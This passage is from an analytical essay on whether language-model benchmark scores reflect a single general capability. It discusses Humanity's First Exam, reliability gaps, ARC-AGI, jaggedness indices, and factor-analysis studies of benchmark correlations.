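Each candidate question first had to be one that current models sometimes got wrong. In May and June 2026, the team put each question four times to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1. A single wrong answer from any of them met this condition. The question also had to be simple to explain, easy for people without expertise, and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. The researchers ended up with 321 seed questions,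 and the final exam covers 20 abilities. Faisal reports that at least three of four independent human raters correctly answered each seed question in the final exam.

The team evaluated 18 models, sampling each prompt six times without a system prompt, web search or code. The five best models had single-try accuracy of 96% to 98%, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which counts a family of four prompts only if the model gives four correct answers on each. Their stricter scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

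The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. This suggests that the best models make fewer mistakes on these easy questions than people do, although the raters' figure may not cover exactly the same prompts as the models' scores. On ClockBench, by contrast, people are far ahead.

Kelly and colleagues classed 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks this down further, attributing 31% of all wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% to miscounted objects. The 73% partly reflects the mix of prompts, since 316 of the 544 (58%) include an image. But by a simple calculation, the error rate on prompts with images was still at least about twice the rate on text. Letting a model reason for longer also helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

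Claude Fable 5.2 shares the top of Epoch's index with GPT-6.2 Astra, but Faisal reports a strict score of only 73.7% for Fable, against 92.4% for Astra. At least four models that rank below Fable on the index also beat it on the strict score. With 136 families, each score has a standard error of two to four points. Fable's 7-point gap to Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranks fifth on the strict score, could be chance, but its 12-point gap to the top five's average is harder to explain that way.

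Other image tests show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in early 2026, ranked last on ClockBench in the Stanford report, and Ho and colleagues had found that several Claude models did worse on GeoBench than Epoch's equation predicted. Anthropic's models seem consistently weaker with images than their overall level suggests. This is the best evidence against a single dimension from these easy tasks, but it comes from a few tests and doesn't show how large the effect is across all benchmarks.

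### Missing ability or unreliability

Kelly and colleagues asked whether models fail elementary tasks because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. They compared the strict score with a lenient one that credits a model for succeeding at least once in four tries. The top five models all reached 100% on the lenient score. They call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for the least consistent of the 18 models.

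The two scores depend very differently on p, the chance that a model answers a prompt correctly on one try. In four independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, and the chance of four successes is p⁴.

| Chance on one try | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | nearly 100% | 89% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 25% | 68% | 0.4% |

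The last row could describe a model that guesses at random among four plausible answers. Such a model would succeed at least once on two-thirds of prompts, so a high lenient score can overstate a model's ability to do a task. Guessing is less of a concern for the leading models, whose single-try scores are close to 100%, and there are few prompts on this exam that they cannot answer at all.

Their mistakes are clustered rather than random, however. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly on a single try. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, Astra would get all 16 answers right in about 70% of the families (0.978 to the power of 16). It did so in 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of families. In the 7.6% of families where it made any mistake, it got an average of 29% of the answers wrong (2.2 divided by 7.6), or between four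 and five of the 16. If its mistakes were independent, it would average just over one wrong answer in such families.

Astra's failures therefore fall between the two explanations. It is completely reliable in most families and has a real weakness in a few, though it usually succeeds even there. Averages over the whole exam hide this, as would calling the model "96 to 98% reliable".

A single scale would also produce a gap between what a model can do and what it does every time. Epoch's equation gives a model a probability of success, and unless that probability is 0 or 1, succeeding every time is less likely than succeeding once. A stricter scoring rule therefore works like a harder benchmark and need not involve a new ability. The gap would count against a single dimension if reliability and capability ranked the models differently, for example if the most consistent model on easy questions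 were not the most capable. Fable's result may be an example of this, but it could equally reflect weaker vision.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Models at first failed at François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which people could solve, but later caught up. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. Morris and colleagues put the average human score at 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released later the same year, scored 75%.

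A small gain on the capability index can move models from well below the human average on ARC-AGI to above it in one generation, which looks like the sudden arrival of a new ability. The step from 41% to 75% is about 1.5 in log-odds. Epoch estimated ARC-AGI's discrimination at 0.21 per index point, so a gain of about 7 points would be enough, or six months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. On a benchmark with a steep curve, models go from failing to passing quickly, and people are likely to notice the failure and then the success without seeing the steady rise in the index.

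In 2026, ARC-AGI-3 changed the set-up by presenting puzzles without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it, but this doesn't mean that models have got worse since the 75% score on ARC-AGI-1, because the tests are different. The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on both the set-up and the model, as the car-wash answers did.

Each new version of the series uses puzzles that people can solve and current models cannot, so a low first score is expected.

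### Measuring distance from the human profile

The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues rests on z-scores, a model's distance from the human average on each task in human standard deviations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 13.20 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1 it is (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02. With z-scores capped at 3 in either direction, the index for N tasks is:

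J = √( (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)² )

Here z_i is the capped score on task i and z̄ is the average capped score. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores, which gives 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, whose z-scores are 2.29 and 0.47.

The result depends on which people the models are compared with. Morris and colleagues compare the model with expert competitors in mathematics, but with a broader group on the puzzles. If the comparison were with average adults, both models' mathematics scores would probably reach the cap of 3, and the index would be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

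The choice of tasks matters even more. On the older ClockBench leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro read 18.9% of the clocks and Gemini 3 Pro read 28.9%, against 90.7% for people. Assuming people's clock scores have a standard deviation of 20 points or less, both models are at the lower cap of −3. Adding this third task raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's index to 2.05 and Gemini 3 Pro's to 2.19. The newer model is now more jagged than the older one instead of less, although it scored higher on all three tests.

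We therefore can't tell from the index how many dimensions separate the models. The table below gives invented z-scores for two groups of models on two tests.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 2 | 1 |

P, Q and R are uneven in the same way, and each scores higher than the last by the same amount on both tests, so one number fully describes the differences between them. S and T each lead on a different test, so no single number can rank them on both. All five have the same jaggedness index, which therefore can't distinguish these two cases. Distinguishing them requires comparing the models with one another, and the human average cancels out of that comparison.

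A recent robotics test produced an uneven profile. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had nine models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could make the robot play a toy piano.

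Being able to play the piano but not do laundry seems bizarre to a person, but this combination does not distinguish the models from one another on the navigation and laundry tasks. Their overall scores did differ: Astra scored 71.0, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1. Fable came second in a test that used a camera, which suggests that its trouble with pictures does not extend to every visual task.

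The equipment around a model can also cause such failures. Laurente-Ticong describes a separate experiment in which Astra directed physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the same model, the arms succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts using the original control software and in all 10 using improved software.

### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Researchers often keep a task in a benchmark because models get it wrong, which limits what the results can show about overall capability. For example, the makers of Humanity's Last Exam tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model could answer, as the University of Sydney (2026) explains. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%, partly because of how the questions were selected. Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

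Humanity's First Exam applies the same principle to easy tasks, though its filter is weak. If all five models in the panel would get a question right 97% of the time, there is still a 46% chance of at least one mistake in their 20 attempts, which is enough to keep the question. Many questions may therefore have been included because of one unlucky answer, and models would make fewer mistakes on them in a second round even without improving. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models on the exam over six months, and this effect could explain some of it. Google also offered prizes to the public for everyday questions that current models get wrong, so questions in future versions may be more heavily selected for model failure.

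A test like this can prove that weaknesses exist, but it can't show how common they are. Requiring failures to be shocking also selects the tasks on which models and people differ most, so a jaggedness index computed from those tasks would be high by construction. People would look uneven too on an exam made up of optical illusions and memory slips.

Choosing questions because a model misses them can create misleading rank crossings. Suppose two models each get 80% of everyday questions right, and their mistakes are random and independent. A benchmark made only of questions the first model misses would give it 0% and the second about 80%. A benchmark made from the second model's mistakes would reverse the scores. Together, the benchmarks would look like strong evidence for two dimensions, although the models are equally good at everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues reduced this risk by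 using models from three companies, and they did not use the newer models at the top of their ranking to choose the questions.

The failures still matter to people who use the models. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, a 23-step task is more likely to fail than to succeed. Because Astra's errors cluster, a task made up of things it does well would succeed more often than this, and one that relied on counting objects in pictures could succeed much less often. IEEE Spectrum (2025) describes researchers who tested models on computer-generated clock images and warned that similar failures could have more severe consequences in medical imaging or self-driving cars.

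Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one commentator's judgement of one model, not a benchmark result. But few benchmarks measure this ability, so a residual there could be large without appearing in an index.

Selecting for failures is less of a flaw in forecasts of when AI will reach human level. If "human level" means matching people on every task, the date depends on whichever task takes longest, and searching for the remaining failures is the right way to find that task. ClockBench shows how uncertain such a date is. GPT-5.4 High was 2.2 log-odds short of the human score. If the test had the same discrimination as ARC-AGI, closing that gap would take about 10 index points, or nine months at the recent pace. If it had WeirdML's flatter curve,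 it would take about 27 points, or two years. A forecaster can't choose between these estimates from the index value alone, and the time would be different again if a developer trained its next model specifically to read clocks.

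## How much of the variation between models one factor explains

Factor analysis of many models' scores on many benchmarks can show how much of the variation between models a single number per model reproduces, and whether the rest contains a pattern or only noise. It can therefore show how much departures from a single scale, such as Claude models' trouble with images, matter across all the benchmarks.

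### From a table of scores to factors

Once the benchmarks are on the same scale, each has a variance of 1, so p benchmarks have a total variance of p. The eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are the variances along each principal component. They add up to p, so dividing one by p gives that component's share of the total. For the five invented models in the earlier table, the eigenvalues are 2.58, 0.42 and almost 0, so the first component's share is 2.58/3, or 86%.

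If every pair among p benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + (p − 1)r and each of the others is 1 − r. For ten benchmarks with r = 0.73, the first eigenvalue is 7.57, or 76% of the variance, and the other nine are 0.27 each. If the correlations differ, using their average in the first formula gives a lower bound on the first eigenvalue. A second large component appears only when some benchmarks correlate more strongly with one another than with the rest.

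Chance also produces such groupings. Two columns of random numbers typically have a correlation of about ±1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models, which gives ±0.5 for five models, ±0.19 for 29 and ±0.04 for 591. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding how many factors are real, and the most common one is parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes it as a comparison with simulated data. Researchers generate many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, compute their eigenvalues and average them. The first factor counts as real if its eigenvalue exceeds the average first eigenvalue of the random tables, the second if it exceeds their average second eigenvalue, and so on until a factor fails the test.

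The threshold depends heavily on the size of the table. For a random table of n models and p tasks, the largest eigenvalue usually lies a little below (1 + √(p/n))². It is about 3.5 for 29 models and 27 tasks, and about 1.3 for 591 models and 12 tests. A factor must therefore be larger to pass in a small table than in a very large one, where a slight but consistent pattern is enough.

Kearns applied the method to a large sample of openly available models and 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. The scores had an average rank correlation of 0.64. The first eigenvalue was 11.70 out of 19, or 62% of the total variance, and parallel analysis kept five factors. When Kearns fitted five factors, the largest accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together, and the next for 16%. The 72% is higher than the 62% mainly because its total excludes variance that none of the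 five factors explains, so published shares are comparable only if they use the same total.

### Three factors in 2023, one in 2024

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reported what they believed was the first study of this kind on language models. They used the scores of 29 models from the GPT-3 generation on 27 tasks from HELM, a public test suite. The tasks included summarising news articles, school mathematics and predicting the next word of a text. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances how well a solution fits against how simple it is, and got three.

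Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively. The three-factor solution fit the data poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, when researchers usually want at least 0.95, and its estimation error of 0.26 was about three times the usual limit. Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small sample. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, also found three factors with largely the same tasks in each, so the grouping is more trustworthy than the percentages.

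BLOOM, an open model without instruction tuning (training a model to carry out requests), scored higher on language modelling than OpenAI's instruction-tuned text-davinci-003, at 1.06 against 0.47, but much lower on reasoning, at −0.01 against 3.58. These scores are in units close to standard deviations. Across the 29 models, instruction tuning correlated at −0.50 with language modelling and 0.44 with reasoning, probably because it moves a model away from imitating text and towards answering. This rank crossing matters little to users who want tasks done, since they would rarely need the ability on which BLOOM was ahead.

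The nearly equal shares of 33% and 31% are weaker evidence against one dominant dimension than they look, because they depend on how the factors were rotated. Rotating the axes changes how much variance each factor explains, but not how well the factors together reproduce the correlations. Researchers usually choose a rotation that makes each factor easy to name. Suppose six benchmarks each load 0.8 on a general factor, while three of them also load 0.4 on a second factor and the other three load −0.4. Averaging the squared loadings gives each factor's share of the variance, so the general factor explains 64% and the second explains 16%. After a 45-degree rotation, the first three benchmarks load 0.85 on one new factor and 0.28 on the other, and the remaining three do the reverse. Each factor now explains 40%, although every predicted score is the same as before.

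Burnell and colleagues used a rotation that lets factors correlate, and the factors they found correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51. The 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so the first component before rotation must explain at least 58% of the variance. Their data therefore fit one large factor and some smaller ones as well as they fit three abilities.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a far larger sample. It started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, and removing near-copies left 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73.

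Parallel analysis indicated one factor, but models with one and two factors both fit badly. Ilić and Gignac note that parallel analysis gets the number of factors wrong in about a quarter of cases. They settled on a bifactor model, which has a general factor for all the tests and a narrower, independent factor for the knowledge and reading tests. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. Its loadings averaged 0.81, compared with 0.50 for the narrower factor. Ilić and Gignac also had to let three pairs of very similar tests share variance beyond what the factors explained, and they adopted the final structure after their planned one, with four group abilities, failed.

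In people, the general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variance in mental tests, and the average correlation between tests is 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac offer two reasons for the higher figures in models. Their tests had a median of 300 questions, too many to give a person, so luck affected the scores less. The tests were also narrow, since all used text and none measured spatial ability. Neither reason seems to account for the whole difference. For the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was still 0.63. Even the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

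### Agreement between newer benchmarks

Those studies used open or early models and tests that are now too easy for leading systems. Epoch AI compared the benchmarks on its hub, some of which include models from as late as the end of 2025. It kept benchmarks that shared at least five models with every other benchmark in the set, which left 15 or 17 (its write-up gives both numbers), and computed rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. One passage of the write-up swaps the last two figures, but only this order fits Epoch's statement that agreement is nearly as high across categories as within them.

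If scores follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks means that two randomly chosen models rank in opposite orders on them about 23% of the time. Some of these reversals are due to chance. The correlation estimates are also rough, because two benchmarks with only five models in common can correlate strongly by accident. Epoch reports a higher median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the individual benchmarks, but it calculates the index from those same benchmarks.

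Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed a more complete table of 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor explains at least 58% of the variance in each. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

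They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, each in text and image versions. The models had to identify the missing piece of a pattern (Raven's matrices), find hidden tokens without reopening boxes (a memory test), and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Their average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.97.

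The image version of Raven's matrices, by contrast, correlated at only 0.09 with the general average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's visual puzzles. If the low figure held up in a larger sample, the general factor would explain very little of the variation in visual pattern-finding. But if the 0.09 correlation covers all ten models, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.7, and the 0.87 correlation rests on only six models. On all three tests, models did better with text than with images, whereas people scored 81% on the matrices as pictures and about 44% as text.

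### The second component in Epoch's data

Parallel analysis gave a less clear result when Epoch AI applied it to the data behind its capability index. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, taking the best score when a model had several reasoning settings. It filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, weighted by similarity, and then computed principal components.

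The first component held about half the variance. All its weights were positive and of similar size. Among the twelve benchmarks that make up 80% of the total, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath's Tier 4. The second component was slightly larger than random data would produce, and no later component came near that size. Epoch calls the second borderline significant and treats the later ones as noise. The benchmarks below make up just over 80% of the second component.

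| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
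| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Models that score high on this component are better at agentic tasks, in which they take many steps on their own, and worse at vision and hard mathematics than their general level implies. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, and GPT-5 scored lowest. Epoch therefore named the component "Claudiness".

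The opposite signs make rank crossings possible. Suppose an OpenAI model leads a Claude model by d on the first component, and the Claude model leads by e on the second. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the two components together put the OpenAI model ahead by 0.19d + 0.26e, which is positive for any positive d and e. The Agent Company is not among the twelve main benchmarks of the first component, so its weight on that component should be no more than 0.19. The OpenAI model's lead on The Agent Company is then at most 0.19d − 0.42e, which is negative once e exceeds about 0.45d. Past that point, the Claude model is ahead on office tasks and behind on mathematics.

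How often this happens depends on the size of the second component, which can be roughly estimated because the component is borderline. In random tables with 30 to 39 benchmarks and 50 to 150 models, the second component explains 5% to 9% of the variance. If Epoch's table is that size, its second component is about a tenth to a sixth as large as the first, and models are spread two to three times as widely on the first component as on the second. A typical gap e between two models would then be about 0.3 to 0.4 times a typical gap d, below the 0.45 needed for a crossing. Crossings would be common between models of similar general level but rare between models that are far apart.

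The component could still be partly an artefact. Filling in missing scores from similar models makes members of one family look more alike than they are, which could help cluster them at one end of the component. But Claude models' residuals on the image test GeoBench fit the same pattern. The mathematical half of the pattern has held up less well. In 2026 Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath Tier 4, whereas Fable 5.2 still trailed weaker models on the mostly visual Humanity's First Exam. The vision deficit therefore looks like the more lasting departure from a single capability dimension.

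Epoch considers the component weak evidence that developers raise abilities one at a time instead of improving one underlying ability.

### Single questions instead of whole benchmarks

A benchmark score averages over many questions, which can hide differences between them. With individual answers, one can also test whether a single ability accounts for which questions models get right and wrong.

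*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares how well six factor structures fit the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The six benchmarks covered instruction following, mathematics, graduate science, general knowledge, mixed reasoning puzzles and reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues specified the structures in advance instead of letting the data suggest a number of factors. They drew repeated samples of questions because fitting every question at once would have taken too much computation. The table gives each structure's misfit (RMSEA, where lower is better) and how well it predicted answers not used in the fitting (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the structure gives a correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing.

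| Structure | Misfit | Prediction of unseen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One general ability acting through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One general ability plus six independent narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| One general ability plus six correlated narrower ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

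Hardy and colleagues prefer a structure with one general ability and six independent narrower ones, the bifactor structure that Ilić and Gignac also chose. It predicts unseen answers as well as any other structure and fits almost as closely as the most flexible one. They reject a single dimension, though it already predicts unseen answers well, scoring 0.90, and adding the narrower abilities raises the score to 0.95. The names of the six benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what the narrower abilities are, because the more flexible structures still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random.

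Among the narrower abilities, instruction tuning raised the one specific to the instruction-following test by 1.82 units and lowered the one specific to reasoning about stories by 1.03. The loss is less certain than the gain because its size varied much more across samples. In a different set of models, Burnell and colleagues also found that instruction tuning was linked positively to one ability and negatively to another. Both results are evidence against a strict single dimension, because if there were only one, a change in training would move every score in the same direction.

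Ranking the models by the general factor alone gave an order that correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. A single number therefore gives a fairly good estimate of a model's rank but does not reliably identify the best model.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, studied a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Researchers often treat the total MMLU score as a measure of general capability. Using about 14 million answers from 1,000 open models, Paquin and Jain fitted the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, but to each question. They compared a version with one ability to a version with two, one for science, technology and mathematics (3,153 questions) and one for everything else (10,889). The benchmark's designers had already divided the subjects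 this way, so the split did not depend on the results.

The two abilities correlated at 0.965. If both follow bell curves, two randomly chosen models would rank in the same order on both about 92% of the time. The version with two abilities still predicted held-out answers better, with an improvement eight times its standard error. Paquin and Jain conclude that the two halves of MMLU do not measure one interchangeable ability.

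That improvement is small, though with 14 million answers it is statistically unmistakable. Adding the second ability raised the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the predictions make the actual answers, by 243.6 over the 5% of answers that Paquin and Jain had set aside. That 5% is about 700,000 answers, so the probability of a typical answer rose by a factor of about 1.0003.

The difference matters in practice for only some models. Most models' ability in science was within a quarter of a standard deviation of their ability elsewhere, but Qwen2-72B, which does especially well at reasoning, was 0.88 higher in science. Of the 50 models with the best totals, 11 were not among the 50 best in science. About seven also dropped out of the top 50 when models were ranked on random sets of the same number of questions, so much of the change comes from the small number of science questions.

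### Why the counts differ

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found the most factors, eight, across 60 models and 44 tasks in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They gave the factors names such as long-document comprehension, domain knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The table compares their result with the others.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method of choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Hull method | Three factors with 33%, 31% and 17% |
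| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then fit | General factor with 66%, one narrower factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | Parallel analysis | First component with about 50%, a borderline second |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Eigenvalue above 1, 85% of variance | Eight factors |
| Kearns | Large leaderboard sample | 19 puzzle sets | Parallel analysis | Five factors, the largest with 72% of shared variance |
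| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor with 75% |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six structures | General factor plus one per benchmark |
| Paquin and Jain | 1,000 | 14,042 questions from one benchmark | One ability against two | Two abilities that correlate at 0.965 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies counted factors. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 (Kaiser's rule) and checked that together they explained 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule does not account for the number of models. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.3 and the eighth is still nearly 2, so a factor can pass Kaiser's rule and fail parallel analysis. Kearns had 19 columns and a large number of models. In a table that size, all the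 random eigenvalues are close to 1, so factors that add little pass parallel analysis.

Maimon and colleagues defend their eight factors by showing that they are stable. Leaving out 30% of the models rotated the factors by less than 14 degrees, and leaving out any one task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. They also compared their results with Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. Across the 13 models on both lists, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena rating. A plain average of the task scores did better, at about 0.86. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to a few tasks that happen to resemble what Arena users ask, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer the factors over a plain average for predicting overall preference. The factors are more useful for showing that two models with nearly the same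 Arena rating have different strengths.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. An analysis can find a factor only if several tests share something the others lack. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because four of their tasks measured almost nothing but language modelling. Haznitrama and colleagues left MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, out of their factor analysis, so they could not have found a vision factor. Epoch's table contained two vision tests and four agentic ones, enough for a second component to emerge.

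The scale of the scores can also change how much variance one factor appears to explain. With ordinary percentages, Kearns found that the largest factor explained 72% of the shared variance. When he converted the same scores to log-odds and kept the same number of factors, the three largest explained 41%, 37% and 14%. Log-odds stretch the differences near 0% and 100%, so scores at the extremes count for more. Rotation may also have contributed to the change, so neither 72% nor 41% is enough on its own to establish how dominant one dimension is.

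The studies also differ in which models they include. Burnell and colleagues mixed models with and without instruction tuning, which brought out the contrast between predicting text and reasoning. Studies of open leaderboards include many slightly altered copies of the same few models. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models represent 50 combinations of family and size. Mixing old and new models in a sample can also produce a strong general factor, as Krakauer's work on how the factor changes over time suggests.

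Finally, the share of variation that one factor explains depends on whether one analyzes single questions or whole benchmarks. Suppose that any two questions correlate at 0.10 across models, whichever benchmarks they come from. A general factor then explains only about 10% of the variation in a single answer. But if each benchmark has 100 questions, luck on individual questions largely cancels out, and two benchmark totals correlate at 0.92. Now suppose that questions from the same benchmark correlate at 0.12, while those from different benchmarks still correlate at 0.10. The totals then correlate at only 0.78, and adding more questions cannot raise this above 0.10/0.12, or 0.83, because averaging removes luck but keeps whatever a benchmark's questions have in common, including narrow skills. The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is barely visible in individual answers, but it is enough to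 change the order of a fair number of models between the two benchmarks.

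## Whether the general factor is an effect of release date, model size or choice of tests

Most factor studies pool models of different ages and sizes, and newer and larger models tend to do better on every kind of test. Among children, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly without sharing an underlying ability, because both increase with age. The general factor in benchmark scores could similarly result from differences in release date and model size, or from researchers' choice of tests.

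### How a shared trend produces correlation

Suppose two abilities have nothing in common except that both improve with time. A model's score on each is the sum of a shared time trend and a part specific to that ability. Across several years of releases, the trend has a variance of 4 and each specific part has a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 5, 4 of it shared, so the abilities correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. Among models from a single year, the trend has less time to change, so its variance is only 0.25 and the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

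Suppose ten abilities are unrelated except that all improve in a straight line with release date, and that this trend accounts for 80% of the variance in each ability across four years of evenly spaced releases. The first principal component would then account for 82% of the total variance. The variance due to the trend grows with the square of the length of the period, so among models released within one year, the trend would account for 20% of the variance in each ability and the first component for 28% of the total.

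Epoch AI warns that its correlations between benchmarks may depend on the range of release dates covered. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Over such a short period, some models might rank differently on different benchmarks.

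However, a single ability could produce the same figures. Suppose the part with a variance of 4 is general capability and the separate parts are measurement error. Models from one year differ less in capability, but the error is as large as before, so the correlation again drops from 0.8 to 0.2. Weak correlations among models of similar age therefore do not by themselves count against a single dimension. A second test of the same skill would help, because a real strength or weakness would recur on it and measurement error would not. Claude models' trouble with images does recur across tests.

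### Removing release date

Krakauer tested the objection on 39 models and 14 benchmarks. The models date from February 2019 to December 2025, and most of the scores come from developers' own reports. Only 246 of the table's 546 cells contain a score (45%, although the paper gives 42%). Old models lack scores on new benchmarks, and new models often lack them on old ones. The main analysis therefore uses only the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and HumanEval (short programs).

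The first principal component explained 90% of the variance on these benchmarks. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept the deviations. Release date alone explained between 47% (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. The deviations still correlated positively for all ten pairs of benchmarks, at 0.71 on average, and their first component explained 77% of the remaining variance. Only the first component passed parallel analysis.

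Models that were ahead of their time in mathematics also tended to be ahead in science and coding. If the benchmarks had shared only a trend, the deviations would have been uncorrelated, so this is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. The 77% could still be too high. Scores that level off near 100% do not follow a straight line, so some of the trend probably remains in the deviations. Models from the same month also differ in size, and a small model will fall below the line on every test. The 77% could also be too low if newer models score higher because they are more capable in general, since removing the date would then remove some of the general factor.

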